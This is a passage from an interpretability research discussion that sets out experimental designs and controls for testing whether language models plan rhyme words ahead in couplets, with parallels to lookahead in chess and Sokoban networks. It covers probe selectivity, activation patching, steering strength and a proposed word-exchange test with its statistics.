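The rereading program has no word to exchange before the end, so $m$ and $m'$ come from the same distribution and $\Delta$ averages zero. For the lookahead programs, $\Delta$ should be positive. For example, if "His hunger was a powerful" makes "habit" four times as likely as "rabbit", and "His hunger was like a starving" makes "rabbit" nine times as likely as "habit", then $\Delta=\log 4+\log 9\approx 3.6$.

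### Designs from games and puzzles

For their patching experiments, Jenner and colleagues chose altered chess boards that changed Leela's move but hardly affected a weaker network. From a few hundred candidates per position, they kept a board only if Leela's probability for the original move fell below 10% while the weaker network's log odds fell by no more than 0.2. They also discarded boards that made the player's position much better, because an opponent's queen left open to capture would change Leela's choice without affecting the original tactic.

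A similar test for verse could change "carrot" to "cigarette" in a line that ends in "grab it", so that "habit" becomes a more natural ending for the next line than "rabbit". If this changed the words a large model wrote before the rhyme, but not those a small model wrote, neither the rhyme sound nor the simple associations that both models know could explain the difference. The large model might still just know more associations, so the result would not establish lookahead.

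Another approach is to cut a single path, as Jenner and colleagues did when they zeroed one attention weight. Such a small edit is unlikely to disrupt the whole network, but it can easily miss a mechanism that uses several paths. Ma and Rui found no measurable effect when they replaced the outputs of attention heads one by one at Gemma-3-27B's line break. Replacing the three heads that attended most to the rhyme word did almost nothing, but replacing the top five redirected 46% of lines. If they had tested only single heads, they might have concluded that no heads carried the rhyme to the line break.

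Withholding a tactic from training tests whether a network has a general procedure. One design from the debate about Leela trains a network both to choose moves and to judge whether a position is a forced checkmate. One mating pattern is included in the training data for moves but left out of the data for judgements. A network that looks ahead could still judge the position correctly by following its own moves to the mate, while one that has only learned which patterns mean mate should fail. The result would depend on how much computation the two outputs share and on how broad the missing pattern is, since a network may recognise a narrow one by its similarity to others. It would therefore make sense to withhold broader and broader patterns and see where the judgements fail.

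For verse, one could train a small language model on text that includes "rabbit" in prose but has no poem with a line ending in that word. The rereading program would then have no examples showing that "like a starving" suits a line that rhymes with "grab it". A program that represents "rabbit" could still choose words that lead to it, using phrases learned from prose.

Success on larger puzzles than those in training is good evidence against memorised solutions. It isn't necessarily evidence of lookahead, because a rule like "never push a box into a corner" works on a board of any size. To test for lookahead, the larger puzzles must be ones where following such rules leads to the wrong first move. Failure on larger puzzles is weak evidence against lookahead, since the network may have too few layers for longer solutions.

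Extra computation time has a similar problem, because it should help both a network that works out consequences and one that repeatedly passes constraints between neighbouring squares. The Sokoban results are more informative because the agent's represented future moves improved along with its performance. A language model gets extra time through extra tokens, such as a row of dots between the two lines. Any of the three programs might write a better line with more positions to compute in, so an improvement wouldn't distinguish them.

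### Controls and the errors they prevent

| Control | How to apply it to couplets | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Train the same probe on a copy with random weights | Crediting the network with work that the probe does |
| Random features | Edit the same number of other active features by the same amount | Mistaking general damage for the loss of a plan |
| General text | Probe equally far ahead in ordinary prose | Mistaking the predictability of all text for planning in verse |
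| Matched topics | Compare endings after first lines on the same subject | Mistaking the subject of the poem for a planned word |
| Realistic steering strength | Keep activations within the range they reach in ordinary verse | Mistaking what an edit can force for what the network normally does |
| Unselected examples | Fix the set of lines before examining any activations | Mistaking a few successes for a general ability |

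An untrained network is only a partial check on a probe. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed another, giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training a probe to predict it. The probe can do this only by memorising each word's label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels.

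They tested this on ELMo, an older language model, by predicting parts of speech:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer hardly improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising. This is a reason for caution about the probes in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, which also had a hidden layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether a probe relies on spurious features.

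In a couplet experiment, the random labels might pair "fright" with "table". If a probe at the line break learned such pairs as easily as real rhymes, it might only be detecting "fright". The general-text control would miss this problem, because a probe that predicts "night" whenever it detects "fright" will do well on couplets and badly on ordinary prose, whether or not the model has planned anything.

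However, low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe learned the task without using information in the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.5% on random labels, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. Each random label depends only on the word's identity, which activations usually contain, so that information can account for some of a probe's success on random labels.

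A more specific control for planned words would shuffle the labels only among first lines with the same rhyme. For the carrot couplet, this would mean shuffling "rabbit" and "habit" among first lines that rhyme with "grab it". A probe that detects only the sound would do equally well with real and shuffled labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control for probes that predicted whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer. Patching worked more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, and all 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

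These controls can't show whether the network uses the information a probe detects. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties that their main task doesn't need. Edits that test whether the network uses the information need their own controls.

When Hanna and Ameisen edited random features in their experiments on articles, removing them occasionally made the model worse at choosing the article, but boosting them didn't help. An improvement after boosting the "accountant" features is therefore better evidence that those particular features matter than a decline after removing them. Ma and Rui ran two similar controls at the rhyme word, replacing its activation with zeros or with an activation from a sentence about the weather. Models almost never produced the other prompt's rhyme after either replacement, whereas Gemma-3-27B produced it up to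 96% of the time when the activation came from that prompt.

Jenner and colleagues point out that if the two inputs in a patching experiment differ too much, many activations will differ between the runs, and patching will not isolate the ones specific to lookahead. For couplets, the two first lines should differ only in what the experiment is meant to test.

Steering strengths are hard to compare across methods. In examples from *What's the plan?*, the multiplier was 1.5 for a difference between average activations, 100 for a direction from a sparse autoencoder and 400 for a direction from a probe. Only the first has a natural scale. Reporting how far the edited activations lie outside their normal range would help with the other two. Nainani and colleagues also suggest automatic limits on repeated tokens and on how improbable the edited text is, so that researchers don't have to judge by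 eye which outputs are nonsense.

Drawing many samples from only a few prompts can make a result look more certain than it is. Ma and Rui's peak rate of 63% at Gemma-3-27B's line break came from 20 samples for each of five prompt pairs. Treating these as 100 independent samples would give a 95% interval of about 53% to 72%. Ma and Rui instead resampled whole pairs, which gave an interval of 48% to 78%.

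### A combined test

The strongest feasible test for couplets would combine swapping two rhyming words with regeneration. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-14B would be good models to start with, because the line break affects the rhyme in Gemma but hardly at all in Qwen.

1. Collect 400 first lines on many topics before examining any activations. For each one, sample the model's normal second lines and find two common endings that rhyme with each other. Report how many lines had to be dropped because they had no such pair.
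2. Use the Jacobian lens, fitted on other texts, to find a direction for each of the two words. This makes it less likely that the directions will include the topics of the couplets.
3. Exchange the amounts of the two words in the activations, first at the line break alone and then at the line break and the first few words of the second line.
4. Let the model finish the line without further edits. Remove its last word and the first line, and calculate $\Delta$.
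5. Repeat the test with random directions of the same size, and with the same opening sentence in a prose story.

If $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of "rabbit" and "habit" in an activation $h$, and $v_a$ and $v_b$ are their directions, the exchange is

$$h'=h+(b-a)(v_a-v_b)$$

The exchange gives each word the strength that the other had, so it doesn't need a multiplier. It has no effect if the two words are equally strong, so the test is most informative for lines where one is clearly stronger. The prose version tests whether the exchange merely makes the model write about habits. If so, the model should favour "habit" about as much in a story as in a couplet.

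The test also needs a case where it ought to succeed. Replacing "accountant" with "bookkeeper" just before the article should change "an" to "a" in Qwen3-14B, where there is already good evidence of lookahead. If the test failed there, a negative result for couplets would be only weak evidence against lookahead.

A $\Delta$ clearly above zero and above both controls would be **evidence against backward constraint satisfaction**. The rereading program can't produce this result, because it has no particular word to exchange before the end. If exchanging the words at the line break alone were enough, and blocking later positions from attending to the line break removed the effect, the model would be storing its plan there. If the exchange worked only when it also covered the later positions, the model would probably be recomputing the ending.

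A $\Delta$ close to zero for both versions of the exchange would be **evidence against lookahead**, provided that the article check worked and that exchanging the words at the last position did change the ending. If $\Delta$ had a standard deviation of 2 across the 400 lines, the standard error of its mean would be $2/\sqrt{400}=0.1$. A mean of zero would therefore rule out an average effect much larger than 0.2, which corresponds to a 22% change in the odds. By comparison, the odds changed by a factor of 36 in the invented example above.

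The average could still hide the fact that a model plans only some of its lines, so the results should include how $\Delta$ varies across lines. A negative result also wouldn't rule out a plan in a form that the Jacobian lens can't detect, such as a word made of several tokens.

For chess, a comparable test would train a small network from scratch on data that excludes one mating pattern, and use a weaker network to choose the altered boards. If the trained network still solved the excluded pattern, and editing its representation of the follow-up changed its first move, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't rely only on a list of learned tactics. If it solved similar patterns but did no better than the weaker network on the excluded one, that would be evidence against a general ability to look ahead, though it could still be looking ahead within the tactics it had learned.
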